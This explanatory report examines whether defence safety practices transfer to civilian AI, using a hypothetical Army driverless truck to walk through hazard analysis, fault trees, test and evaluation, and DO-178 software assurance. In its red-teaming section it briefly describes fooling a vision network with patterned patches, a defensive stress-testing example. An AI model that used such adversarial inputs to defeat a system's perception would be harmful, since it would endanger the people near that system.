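# Do safety practices developed under defence contracts transfer to civilian AI deployment?

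## What do defence contracts require, and what would count as transfer?

Armed forces buy much of their equipment from private companies, and their contracts specify how a company must look for dangers in its product and show that the product works. In the United States the buyer is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025. Its suppliers analyse hazards, check software, test systems in realistic conditions and attack their own designs. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) for civilian customers now use practices that look similar. Some of these may have come from defence work, while others may have developed separately or moved from civilian industry into defence. Working out which practices came from defence requires knowing what a defence contract makes a supplier do and what evidence would count as transfer.

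### An imagined purchase

Suppose the US Army wants a driverless truck to carry supplies between depots. The truck navigates with cameras and a neural network trained on examples to recognise people, vehicles and obstacles. Such a network is a learning-enabled component, which is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from machine learning instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Soldiers will walk around the truck in loading yards, and civilian cars will share some of its roads.

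For hazards, the contract would cite the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). The standard binds the truck maker only if a contract cites it. If the contract names the standard but no tasks, only its definitions and general process apply. Anything further, such as a hazard analysis of each subsystem, is a numbered task that the buyer must specify individually. Two contracts can therefore cite the same standard but require very different amounts of work, so anyone reading an old contract has to check which tasks it specifies. The maker must also pass the applicable requirements down to its suppliers, including the firm that makes the cameras.

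Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, with an estimate of how severe and how likely each one is. Suppose the maker's engineers find that the network sometimes misses a soldier crouching beside a stack of crates. Somebody could die, so the severity is "catastrophic", the top category. If the engineers think the accident is unlikely but possible within one truck's life, they rate its probability "remote", and the standard's matrix classes the risk as "serious". If they think it is likely to happen at some point in the truck's life, the risk is "high".

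They then look for remedies in a fixed order of preference. The best remedy is a design that removes the hazard, perhaps a loading arm that lets the truck stay outside the yard. If that isn't possible, they change the design to make the accident rarer or less severe, for instance by capping the truck's speed. The next choice is a safety device, such as a bumper sensor that cuts the power regardless of the network's output, followed by horns and warning lights, and finally signs, training and bright vests. For the most serious hazards, engineers should avoid relying on signs, training and vests alone.

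Engineers assess software separately because they can't estimate a new program's failure rate from historical data. They grade it by how severe an accident could be and how much control the program has over the hardware. A program that drives the truck with no possibility of outside intervention is classed as "autonomous". If an accident could also kill someone, the program requires analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. The bumper sensor might move the program into the "semi-autonomous" category, but the same work would be required as long as a death remained possible. If the maker doesn't do the work, the programme manager must record a high risk and decide whether to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of that risk.

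The contract also requires documents. The Pentagon keeps a catalogue of standard ones, including a safety programme plan, a hazard analysis report and a safety assessment report. The contractor and the buyer share a running record of hazards, which lists the remedy chosen for each, the evidence that the remedy works and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. Much of this is bureaucracy, but it is useful because a buyer can spot a missing report far more easily than careless thinking.

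### Tests, and the person who signs

Before testing starts, the Army draws up a master plan. *DoDI 5000.89 Test and Evaluation* (2020), which binds the Department of Defense's own staff, requires the plan to set out the objectives and measures for each phase of testing, the conditions for starting and finishing it, the data to collect and the source of funding. Planning for the later, realistic tests begins alongside the purchasing strategy so that the contract contains measurable requirements.

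The contractor and the government both carry out developmental testing, which helps engineers improve the design before production begins. Only the government conducts operational testing. This checks whether the system works in realistic conditions before full-rate production or deployment, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98 Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) calls for a vehicle representative of those the Army will field, trained operators, and relevant extremes of environment and threat, so testing a prototype on a dry track with the manufacturer's own staff at the controls would not be enough.

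According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the Pentagon's director of operational testing gives an opinion in the largest programmes on whether the testing was adequate and whether the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. A civilian regulator would ask a different question, since a truck can be suitable for combat and still endanger other road users.

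Two kinds of checking, verification and validation, come between the earlier analysis and these tests. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose in real use. The bumper sensor passes verification if it cuts the power within the specified time. It passes validation if the fully loaded truck stops short of a crouching soldier in mud at dusk. A sensor can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification didn't account for mud.

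Before anyone goes near the truck, someone has to take responsibility for the risk that remains. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) assigns medium and low risks to the programme manager, serious risks to an official at the level of programme executive officer, and high risks to the service's acquisition executive. A representative of the military users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The titles may change, since the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives wide authority over programmes to new "portfolio acquisition executives".

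Under this arrangement, an "acceptable risk" is whatever risk the proper official is willing to take without further remedies. Neither the truck maker's engineers, who estimate the risk, nor the civilian motorists who share the road make that decision. The analysts must consider harm to the public, but the formal agreement comes from the military side.

GAO distinguishes the Pentagon's testing policies, which require a course of action, from its guidance, which testers may generally ignore. A Pentagon guidebook on AI is therefore weak evidence of what any contractor had to do.

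### Assurance and red teaming

All this work aims at assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will do what it should and avoid unacceptable harm. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, add that this confidence holds only while the system operates within its defined scope. Evidence from depot roads in Arizona gives the Army little reason to trust the truck in a crowded port. The researchers, from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University, also warn that assurance methods for conventional software can fall short for AI. Nobody can test a large neural network in every situation or easily reason about whether its output will be correct, and a tiny change in the input may change the output drastically.

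The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, attributes much of the difficulty of testing AI to the requirements. Testers check an aircraft or a radio against fixed performance figures. An AI model may behave quite differently after an update, so testers have to ask what they are testing it against, and ask again when developers retrain it. The committee noted that most current models learn before deployment and then stay fixed until someone retrains them. But each retraining calls for another round of tests, and a contract that treats testing as a stage to finish does not provide well for that.

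Red teaming means testing a plan, an organisation or a system by having people act as its adversary. A red team might fix patterned patches to the crates in the loading yard to see whether the truck's network stops recognising the crates. Kapusta and colleagues describe how two groups of competent specialists can both miss such a weakness, because the security testers look for familiar flaws in the software, the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, and neither group tests the camera with a misleading image.

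The term "red teaming" covers rather different activities. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, notes that the US military has long used red teams to harden its networks against cyberattack. He wants new teams that would try to fool AI systems into breaking the law of armed conflict. The two kinds of team use similar methods but look for failures that have little in common.

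### Five things that can move

If the truck maker then offers a civilian version to a parcel company, the Army's contract does not cover it, because a contract binds only the parties to it. Many of the safety practices developed under that contract may still carry over to the civilian version, or almost none may.

| What moves | How it might happen with the truck | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
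| Vocabulary | The parcel company's engineers rate each "hazard" by severity and probability | Whether anyone acts on the rating |
| People | The maker's chief safety engineer leaves for a robotaxi firm | Whether the new employer gives her the same authority |
| Tools | The parcel company licenses the simulator from the Army project | Whether a bad result can delay a launch |
| Written standards | A civilian committee copies the risk matrix into its own standard | Whether any company has to follow it |
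| Binding obligations | A regulator withholds a permit until a named person accepts the remaining risk | Whether the regulator enforces the rule |

Terms are the easiest part of a safety practice to transfer. Kapusta and colleagues took their definitions of hazard, mishap and risk from the military safety standard and said so, which makes the borrowing easy to document. The standard lists death, injury, illness and damage to property or the environment, but the new definitions replace this list with "harm", which extends to society and to the success of the mission. The standard also prescribes a matrix for assessing risk, whereas their paper requires an assessment but lets developers choose the method. The terms have thus moved from weapons engineering to AI assurance, but still within defence.

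Obligations are much harder to transfer, because someone on the civilian side has to impose them again. A regulator might do this, or a large customer might do it through its own contracts. The maker might also keep using the Army's procedures for all its trucks because running two engineering processes would cost more than one. This last possibility is the most interesting for AI companies that sell one model to everybody, and probably the hardest to observe from outside.

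### When a practice has transferred

A practice developed or required in defence counts as fully transferred if it reached civilian use by a documented route and does the same job there.

Evidence of transfer can include a civilian standard that names its military source, a regulator's account of how it wrote a rule, a defence-funded tool with known civilian users, or an engineer's record of the practices she brought to a new employer. Dates can rule out transfer when the civilian practice came first, but a military practice that came first may still have had no influence on the civilian one.

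Whether a practice still does its job depends on the decision it serves. In the Army's purchase, hazard analysis keeps people away from the truck until an official has accepted the risk. If the parcel company filled in the same matrix a month after launch, for its annual report, that would be partial transfer: the form would have carried over, with a good paper trail, but no decision would depend on it. A binding rule is the easiest proof that a practice still does its job, but a company that voluntarily lets an unfavourable hazard analysis stop a launch has also adopted the practice in full.

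Similarity between military and civilian safety practices is weak evidence of transfer, because engineers in both fields often use the same standards. Kapusta and colleagues used the military standard, but they also drew on civilian ones: ISO 14971 for medical devices, IEC 61508 for the safety of control systems, and the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A hospital supplier and a Pentagon programme could produce nearly identical risk files because both had followed ISO 14971, and someone who saw only the files might wrongly conclude that the supplier's practices came from the Pentagon.

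Civilian practice can also influence defence. In 2024 a Department of Defense working group was assigned to consider adopting non-government standards for system safety, and its options included cancelling the military standard. GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of leading companies, such as testing in repeated short cycles, and found that the policies fell short. The National Academies committee advised the Air Force to adopt the best AI testing practices from universities and the private sector. Callahan argues that the military should adapt industry's methods of AI governance, although he works for Scale AI, which develops AI evaluations. Apart from the borrowing by Kapusta and colleagues, this evidence consists of plans and recommendations, so it does not establish that civilian practice has taken over in defence, but it is a reason not to assume that the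 military version of a practice came first.

### What civilian AI deployment covers

Civilian AI deployment is the use of AI outside the armed forces, by companies, hospitals, public agencies or individuals. It ranges from learning-enabled components in aircraft and cars, such as a network that finds the runway in a camera image, to general-purpose models that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks for anyone with an account. Whether a deployment is civilian depends on how the model is used, so the same model can have civilian and military deployments at the same time.

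The Army's procedures would fit the runway detector better than a general-purpose model. In the military safety standard, a system performs "a designated function within a stated environment". The detector matches that description, and an engineer can list the ways it might fail and estimate the harm from each. A general-purpose model has no designated function, and its environment is whatever users type. A chatbot can also do damage that involves no direct physical harm to people, for example by giving bad legal advice or helping with a fraud. Kapusta and colleagues observe that much of the existing safety literature does not address risks of this kind.

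The European Union's AI Act, which Callahan describes as focused on civilian uses, sorts AI systems by risk and sets strict requirements on data, transparency and human oversight for high-risk ones. These requirements apply whether or not the supplier has ever held a defence contract. If a company with a defence contract carries out a hazard analysis to meet them, the contract is not evidence that the practice came from its defence work.

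## Did military hazard analysis reach civilian industry?

Some military hazard analysis did reach civilian industry. The best-documented case is fault tree analysis, which the US Air Force required in a missile contract in the early 1960s. The US civilian nuclear regulator was teaching it to staff from 1975. Failure modes and effects analysis is older, but its spread beyond the military is harder to trace. The evidence of influence on civilian practice is weakest for MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, and some engineers now use a civilian standard to fill its gaps.

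### Failure modes and effects analysis

This method, usually called FMEA, starts with a list of parts. For each part, an engineer writes down the ways it could fail, what each failure would do to the rest of the system and how serious that would be. A valve gets one entry for sticking open and another for sticking shut, since the consequences differ. Because the engineer considers failures one at a time, the method can miss an accident that happens only when two failures combine.

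Histories usually trace failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure of the late 1940s. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) also dates its military use to the 1940s and mentions its use in the Apollo programme. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) lists FMEA among the common hazard analysis techniques and says hazard analysis is more common in regulated industries such as aerospace, cars, finance and healthcare. The dates are consistent with a transfer from military to civilian use, but neither paper explains how a carmaker or a medical device company came to adopt FMEA. Martelaro and colleagues also cite research suggesting that regulation drives most professional hazard analysis, so where FMEA is compulsory today, a civilian authority probably requires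 it.

### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works back to its causes. According to a history by Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs developed it around 1961 for the Air Force, which wanted to evaluate the launch controls of its Minuteman nuclear missile. Bell's report on the method is dated September 1962.

Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* cites an Air Force contract that by 1963 required fault trees for a launch that nobody had ordered and for a launch that went wrong. Seven companies had to analyse their own equipment and send in the results, with failure mode analyses as supporting data. An integrating contractor combined the results into one analysis of the whole weapon and submitted it to the Air Force every quarter.

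The plan's ground rules show what the method needs. Contractors had to treat failures as random and follow each branch of the tree down to a level where they could readily substantiate the probability of failure. If routine maintenance would find and repair a fault, they had to count it as present for 48 hours. The analysis began from the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated", which leaves little room to consider a mistake in the design itself.

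Boeing also built airliners and carried its engineering methods from its military customers to its civilian ones, so no regulator had to copy them at this stage. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, which replaced a 1966 document of the same name, describes how the company's engineers refined the Minuteman technique, adapted it to aircraft and used it on the Supersonic Transport and other commercial programmes. It refers readers to Navy and Air Force maintenance records for failure rates, so military data could transfer along with the method. The document is partly an advertisement, and it cites the Air Force's rating of Minuteman as its "safest" intercontinental missile without giving accident figures. But it is good evidence of how the method reached civilian aircraft, because Boeing was describing its own work.

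Fault tree analysis reached nuclear power through David Haasl of Boeing, a veteran of the missile programme. Ericson credits him with recognising in 1963 that fault trees could be a major safety tool. From 1975 Haasl helped teach a system safety course for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. More than 200 of the commission's staff and contractors took the course, and the commission wrote its *Fault Tree Handbook* partly to serve as the course text. Haasl's teaching is unusually direct evidence of transfer from a defence programme to a civilian regulator.

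Fault trees later became mandatory as well. *Fault Tree Analysis*, an IEEE overview, describes how they spread into chemical and pharmaceutical engineering and were formally described in an international standard, IEC 61025. It lists aviation software and nuclear instrumentation among the fields whose safety standards require them. Fault trees transferred fully to aviation and nuclear power, if full transfer means that the route is documented and the method does the same job in the new field.

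### A tree with two sensors

Suppose the Army's driverless truck has two obstacle sensors and will kill someone only if both fail. Each has a probability of 0.001 of failing during the truck's life. In a fault tree, the two failures meet at an AND gate, because both must happen to cause the accident. If they are independent, the engineer multiplies them:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

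Now suppose both sensors get their power through one connector, which has a probability of 0.00001 of breaking. A broken connector is enough to blind the truck, so it joins the tree at an OR gate, just below the accident. For rare events the engineer can simply add the branches:

0.00001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011.

The accident is now eleven times as likely, and the connector accounts for about 91% of the risk. Buying sensors that are ten times as reliable would lower the total risk by only 9%, while halving the chance of a broken connector would lower it by 45%. Fault trees are useful in practice because they allow this kind of comparison. Even when the numbers are rough, the drawing shows that a supposedly redundant system depends on a single part.

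### Chauncey Starr and acceptable risk

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, helped to develop the Hiroshima bomb while working on the Manhattan Project. He then joined Atomics International, which was trying to generate electricity commercially from nuclear power. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, credit him with formalising the first frameworks for analysing nuclear risk.

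For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 per million people, which he considered comparable to the risks people normally accept in daily life. He also proposed a stricter design target, about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. The passage that Khlaaf and West quote gives this target as 10⁻⁸ deaths per person per year and also as 0.1 deaths per million people per year. The second figure equals 10⁻⁷, so the two don't agree, but both are at least a thousand times stricter than the upper limit.

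Starr's career shows that expertise moved from defence to civilian industry, but it is weaker evidence that a defence practice did. He set his thresholds for civilian power stations and took his benchmarks from ordinary life and natural disasters. Khlaaf and West identify no military rule that he adapted. A strong nuclear precedent also helps their argument that AI companies should not set their own risk limits.

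### MIL-STD-882 and its matrix

The Pentagon ranks risks using the matrix in MIL-STD-882. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information* lists the first edition as a 22-page document from July 1969. The current version has 106 pages. The standard grew unevenly, because the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) left out the detailed tasks that buyers could write into a contract, and the department restored them in 2012 after requests from both government and industry.

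An engineer using the 2012 edition first places the worst credible accident in one of four severity categories. A catastrophic accident involves a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one might put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one makes someone miss at least a day of work, and anything less serious is negligible. The engineer then chooses a probability level and looks up the risk for that combination of severity and probability.

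| Probability in the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur at some point | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: can be assumed not to occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

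A sixth level, "eliminated", covers hazards that no longer exist. Warnings, training and protective clothing can never move a hazard there.

The Department of Defense generally treats "improbable" as less than one in a million. With independent sensors and no shared connector, the truck's probability of a fatal accident would be exactly at that threshold. The connector raises the probability clearly into the "remote" range, which makes a fatal accident a serious risk and requires a more senior official to make the decision. An engineer who forgot the connector could therefore get approval from someone too junior to give it. The matrix also puts an accident that kills one person in the same severity column as one that kills a hundred.

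ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). But it considers only harm to people, and the amount of mitigation a hazard needs depends on severity, exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it. The paper traces the definition of a safety case in UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, to a British defence standard, but it does not trace the ISO 26262 scheme to the military matrix. Khlaaf and West observe that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones and vice versa, but they do not give the history of any particular borrowing. These sources give little support to the idea that civilian industry took its matrices from the Pentagon.

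There is better evidence of movement from civilian industry to the military. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard on military systems because the military standard gives little detail about which remedies each level of risk requires. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the Pentagon's working group had found 62 gaps in the military standard. The group has been slow to replace it, and the Department of the Air Force's May 2026 safety supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still uses the 2012 edition's risk levels.

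### Two measures that don't add up

An older problem with MIL-STD-882 is that it grades a hardware fault, such as a faulty brake, by its probability, but grades software by how much control it has over the hardware. Hegna (2019) objects in *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification* that these measures are incompatible, so a manager choosing between fixing the brake and fixing the program has no common scale for ranking them.

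He has a point, and a note in the standard partly supports it by explaining that the software table looks like the risk matrix but does not assess risk. The two scales are linked when a contractor skips the required software analysis, because the manager then has to record a risk. But a "high" risk recorded for this reason measures missing work, while a "high" risk for the brake measures the chance and severity of an accident.

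Hegna, a retired safety engineer, proposes testing software on a random sample of the situations it will face in use, tolerating no errors, and converting the result into statistical confidence. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, an engineer needs about three million consecutive tests without a failure, and the sample has to match real use. Hegna's memoir, which he calls "experienced but non-scholarly advocacy", was not peer reviewed. His remedy may be impractical for many systems, but his objection is based on the standard's own text.

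### When the component is a neural network

If the truck's two sensors were replaced with two cameras, each feeding a neural network that detects people, the fault tree would keep its shape. But the engineer could no longer fill in its boxes with much confidence.

A network has no stable failure rate. Boeing's engineers took their figures from tests and from the operating histories of similar parts, and they warned that even an engine fails more often at full power than at idle. A network's error rate can vary far more because it depends on what is in front of the camera. Suppose a network misses one person in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in fog. On a route where 1% of encounters happen in fog, it misses about 2 people in 10,000. On a route where 20% do, it misses about 21 in 10,000, ten times as many, although no part has worn out. Retraining the network changes these rates again.

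The errors are also correlated. Two networks trained on similar images will often miss the same unusual things, such as a soldier crouching beside crates. If each misses one person in 1,000, the AND gate gives a one in a million chance that both miss the same person. But if the second network misses half of the people that the first one misses, the true figure is one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher. The engineer could add a branch for the shared cause, as with the connector, but nobody knows that branch's probability, and it dominates the result. Pairing a camera with radar should help, because radar fails for different reasons, though someone still has to measure how often they fail together.

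Robotaxis sometimes go wrong when nothing has failed in the sense the Minuteman contractors meant. Koopman and Widen describe one that ran into the back of a long, articulated bus. Its sensors had detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracking software discarded that half and followed the front. They also describe mass strandings of robotaxis, including one attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network. A fault tree for a single car could easily leave out an event like that, which disables many cars at once and may block ambulances.

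Civilian carmakers have a standard for part of this problem, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that come from incomplete specifications or from the technical limits of sensors and software, even when every component works as intended. Military safety engineers still had no equivalent in 2023. In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, Green (2023) told a defence industry conference that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI. He quoted the cover letter to a draft revision from January 2021, in which the Air Force called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" and acknowledged that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic programs. The draft included a matrix for grading AI, but it was unfinished.

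Green, a Navy safety engineer, described fourteen tasks for AI developers devised by Bruce Nagy, another Navy engineer. The tasks run from requirements to testing, and developers do more of them when they need more confidence in the system. Green also learned from civilian research on AI, which supplied much of the rest of his material, including a well-known 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities about what could go wrong with a cleaning robot.

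### PHASE and its users

The most developed attempt to adapt hazard analysis to civilian AI starts from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas designed partly in reaction to fault trees. In the early 2000s Leveson argued that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions among people, software and machines, even when no part has failed. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, ask how each control action could be unsafe, and work out the circumstances that would make it unsafe.

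Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: a linear model in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system in Canada that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with fifteen. She then carried out the analyses, which her co-authors reviewed, and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The study produced a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

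STPA's steps carried over, with changes. The list of losses had to include privacy, creativity and a doctor's reputation as well as death and damage. The control diagrams had to allow for changing roles. A sepsis alarm normally advises a doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the alarm in effect controls the doctor. The analysis also identified a hazard that STPA does not usually cover, in which retraining or wider use changes a system faster than its safeguards change. It also revealed problems that an audit of the model alone would miss. For example, the sepsis model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death because a clinician misread the alert.

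The three case studies show that a careful researcher can apply PHASE to very different systems. They don't show that it finds more hazards than another method or prevents any harm, because the study didn't compare it with anything. The paper reports no use in industry, and the only other trial it describes was a pilot with students on a graduate course. It is also doubtful that PHASE derives from defence practice, since Rismani and colleagues present STPA as a break with the older military methods and mention no defence contract behind it.

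Companies may be slow to take up hazard analysis for AI. Martelaro and colleagues, whose work the Department of Defense funded, approached 37 people about the subject and interviewed eight. Formal methods were used mainly by teams in regulated industries. Elsewhere, people tracked hazards in spreadsheets or skipped the work, and some organisations avoided looking for hazards because a written record might make them liable. The interviewees were recruited through personal contacts and are too few to represent industry as a whole. But one of them had invented a hazard analysis method and taken it to a company, which is roughly what PHASE's designers hope to do. The company liked the thinking but found the method too complicated for the team's schedule.

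## Did avionics software assurance begin in defence?

Fault trees moved from a missile programme to airliners, but DO-178, the main standard for aircraft software, moved mostly from civilian to military use. A civilian committee wrote the standard, which sets out how a company should develop and check the programs that run on an aircraft, and armed forces adopted it later. The first edition is older than the military standard it supposedly descends from. A few people from defence helped with a later edition, so defence may have had some influence, but the committee's own history doesn't record any.

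### The dates

In May 1980 RTCA, an American association of aviation bodies from industry and government, set up a committee on digital avionics software. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, had a similar document ready by October but held it back so that the two organizations could write common guidelines. The historical appendix to RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), known as DO-178B, says the first edition of DO-178 came out in January 1982, but RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* gives 1981.

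| Year | Civil standard | US military standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | DO-178 | |
| 1985 | DO-178A | DOD-STD-2167 |
| 1988 | | DOD-STD-2167A |
| 1992 | DO-178B | |
| 1994 | | MIL-STD-498 |
| 2011 | DO-178C | |

The Department of Defense's *Defense System Software Development* (DOD-STD-2167) is dated June 1985, so it can't be the source of DO-178, which was published three years earlier. Some of the confusion may come from the trade press. Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies* (2021) dates the conception of DO-178 to the late 1980s, which would put it after DOD-STD-2167. CrossTalk (2003), a US Air Force software journal, expands "DO" as "Defense Order", although RTCA uses the letters to number its own documents.

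The dates don't rule out all military influence on the first edition. DOD-STD-2167 replaced two older military standards that were themselves revisions, so members of the 1980 committee could have read a predecessor. Military influence on the 1985 revision of DO-178 is slightly more plausible. *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011) describes the first edition as a set of best practices with no specific objectives, and the 1985 revision as full of rigorous requirements for process and documentation. That sounds more like DOD-STD-2167, which came out the same year. But RTCA's history attributes the revision to experience of certifying aircraft and engines.

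The two standards were also written for different readers. DOD-STD-2167 set out six phases of work for a contractor, from analysing requirements to testing the finished program, with documents and formal reviews required throughout. The buyer tailored it to each contract. DO-178 helped a manufacturer convince a civil regulator that an aircraft was fit to fly.

### Who wrote DO-178B?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American civil regulator, asked for another revision in early 1989. The group that considered the request represented airline pilots, airlines, business aviation, the avionics company ARINC and the FAA. The new committee had instructions to examine "existing industry and government standards" and consider adapting them, so it could borrow from DOD-STD-2167A. The resulting document describes a comparison with two international standards, one on software quality and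 one on industrial safety, but none with a military standard.

The committee had more than 200 members. Most came from manufacturers, suppliers and regulators, and the chairmen worked for Boeing and the British civil aviation authority. Two members came from the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) and one from the US Army.

Another member, Bernard Carré, had helped create SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language designed to let tools prove things about a program. DO-178B accepts such proofs, known as formal methods, as an alternative means of meeting its objectives, and the MoD came to recommend them for its own safety-critical software. Defence may have influenced DO-178B in this area, but a membership list doesn't show who proposed what, and civilian researchers were interested in formal methods too.

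### The Perry memorandum and the move into defence

Armed forces long kept their own software standards because they thought military applications had unique needs, according to Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178B and DO-254*. In a June 1994 memorandum on purchasing in general, the US defence secretary, William Perry, told the services to prefer commercial standards to military ones. Garlington (1995) reported in *DOD-STD-2167a*, a post on an online Ada programmers' forum, that the memorandum had "sidetracked" the planned replacement for the software standard DOD-STD-2167A, and that people were trying to turn the draft into a commercial standard. He believed no official replacement existed yet, although MIL-STD-498 is dated December 1994.

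The military's later use of DO-178 is consistent with Perry's policy, but that doesn't prove the policy caused it. The rules of individual armed forces are better evidence. In *Aviation Software*, Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, requires rigour in proportion to the worst failure a program could cause and tells designers to achieve it by applying DO-178C. DASA warns that the Pentagon's software safety handbook and a comparable British defence standard are largely guidance, and may leave gaps in the evidence if engineers apply them without thought. So DASA prefers the civilian standard partly because it is more definite.

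The American and British rules are looser. According to DASA, the US military's airworthiness handbook lets programmes choose between military and civilian standards, so a programme can use MIL-STD-882E for system safety and DO-178C for software. Britain accepts the civilian standards but allows older aircraft to stay under British standards.

Figures for military adoption of DO-178 are scarce and tend to come from vendors. Vector Software's *Modernizing the Fleet Using VectorCAST* describes an upgrade of 19 Turkish Air Force C-130 transports, in which 23 systems had to meet the most demanding level of DO-178B. Vance Hilderman, whose company sells DO-178 training, told Military Embedded Systems that the standard was "almost mandatory" for militaries worldwide. In the same article, however, one supplier said that European ministries had required civil certification levels for decades, while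 the Pentagon had resisted because of the cost and was only beginning to change. Another said most drones were bypassing DO-178C.

Australia is a clear case of transfer from civilian industry to defence, by the same test used for transfer from defence to civilian industry. Its military regulator names the civilian source, and the standard is used in both settings to decide whether software is fit to fly. In the United States the transfer is partial, because a programme may choose an alternative.

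### How DO-178C works

Engineers start with the aircraft and ask what would happen if a function stopped, worked incorrectly or did something unintended. John Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* notes that the last two are often more serious than losing the function. The worst credible result sets the software's development assurance level, or DAL. The examples below come from Aerospace Testing International, and the coverage rules come from AFuzion's *DO-178C Introduction Whitepaper*.

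| Level | Worst result of a failure | Example | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Flight controls | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Brakes | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | Flight management | Every statement |
| D | Minor | Maintenance recorder | No coverage rule |
| E | No effect | Passenger entertainment | No coverage rule |

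Probability does not affect the choice of level. A program that fails under certain conditions will fail whenever they recur, so DASA holds that its failure cannot sensibly be assigned a likelihood. Under the military safety standard, by contrast, the level also depends on how much control the program has over the hardware.

Each level has a list of objectives that grows longer and stricter towards level A. An objective might be that the code complies with the design, and the manufacturer must produce evidence that it does. For some objectives the evidence must be independent, meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to get faults corrected. AFuzion, Hilderman's company, estimates that level C takes about 35% more effort than level D and that level A costs only slightly more than level B. The company has an interest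 in making the higher levels look affordable.

Traceability connects all this work. Suppose an aircraft must raise its spoilers, the panels that reduce lift after landing, when the pilot has armed them and either main wheel is turning. Engineers break this down into detailed requirements, such as the speed at which a wheel counts as turning. They link each requirement, in both directions, to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If a line of code has no linked requirement, either somebody forgot to write the requirement or the line shouldn't be there.

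Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. If no test reached some of the code, this suggests that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code can never run.

Regulators approve the aircraft or engine, and they approve software only as part of it. RTCA's documents are formally recommendations that it has no power to enforce. DO-178C matters because the FAA accepts it as a way of showing that software meets the airworthiness rules.

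### Four tests for "A and (B or C)"

The rule for level A is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. In the spoiler example, the program raises the panels if "A and (B or C)" is true, where A is "armed", B is "left wheel turning" and C is "right wheel turning". The whole expression is a decision, and A, B and C are its conditions.

A tester could satisfy the level B rule with two tests, one that raises the spoilers and one that doesn't. For level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome while the other two stay fixed. There are eight possible combinations, but four are enough:

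| Test | A: armed | B: left wheel | C: right wheel | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Raised |
| 2 | False | True | False | Down |
| 3 | True | False | False | Down |
| 4 | True | False | True | Raised |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, so they show that arming matters. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the left wheel, and tests 3 and 4 for the right. Three tests would be too few because they form only three pairs. If one pair differs only in A and another only in B, the third differs in both, so no pair isolates C.

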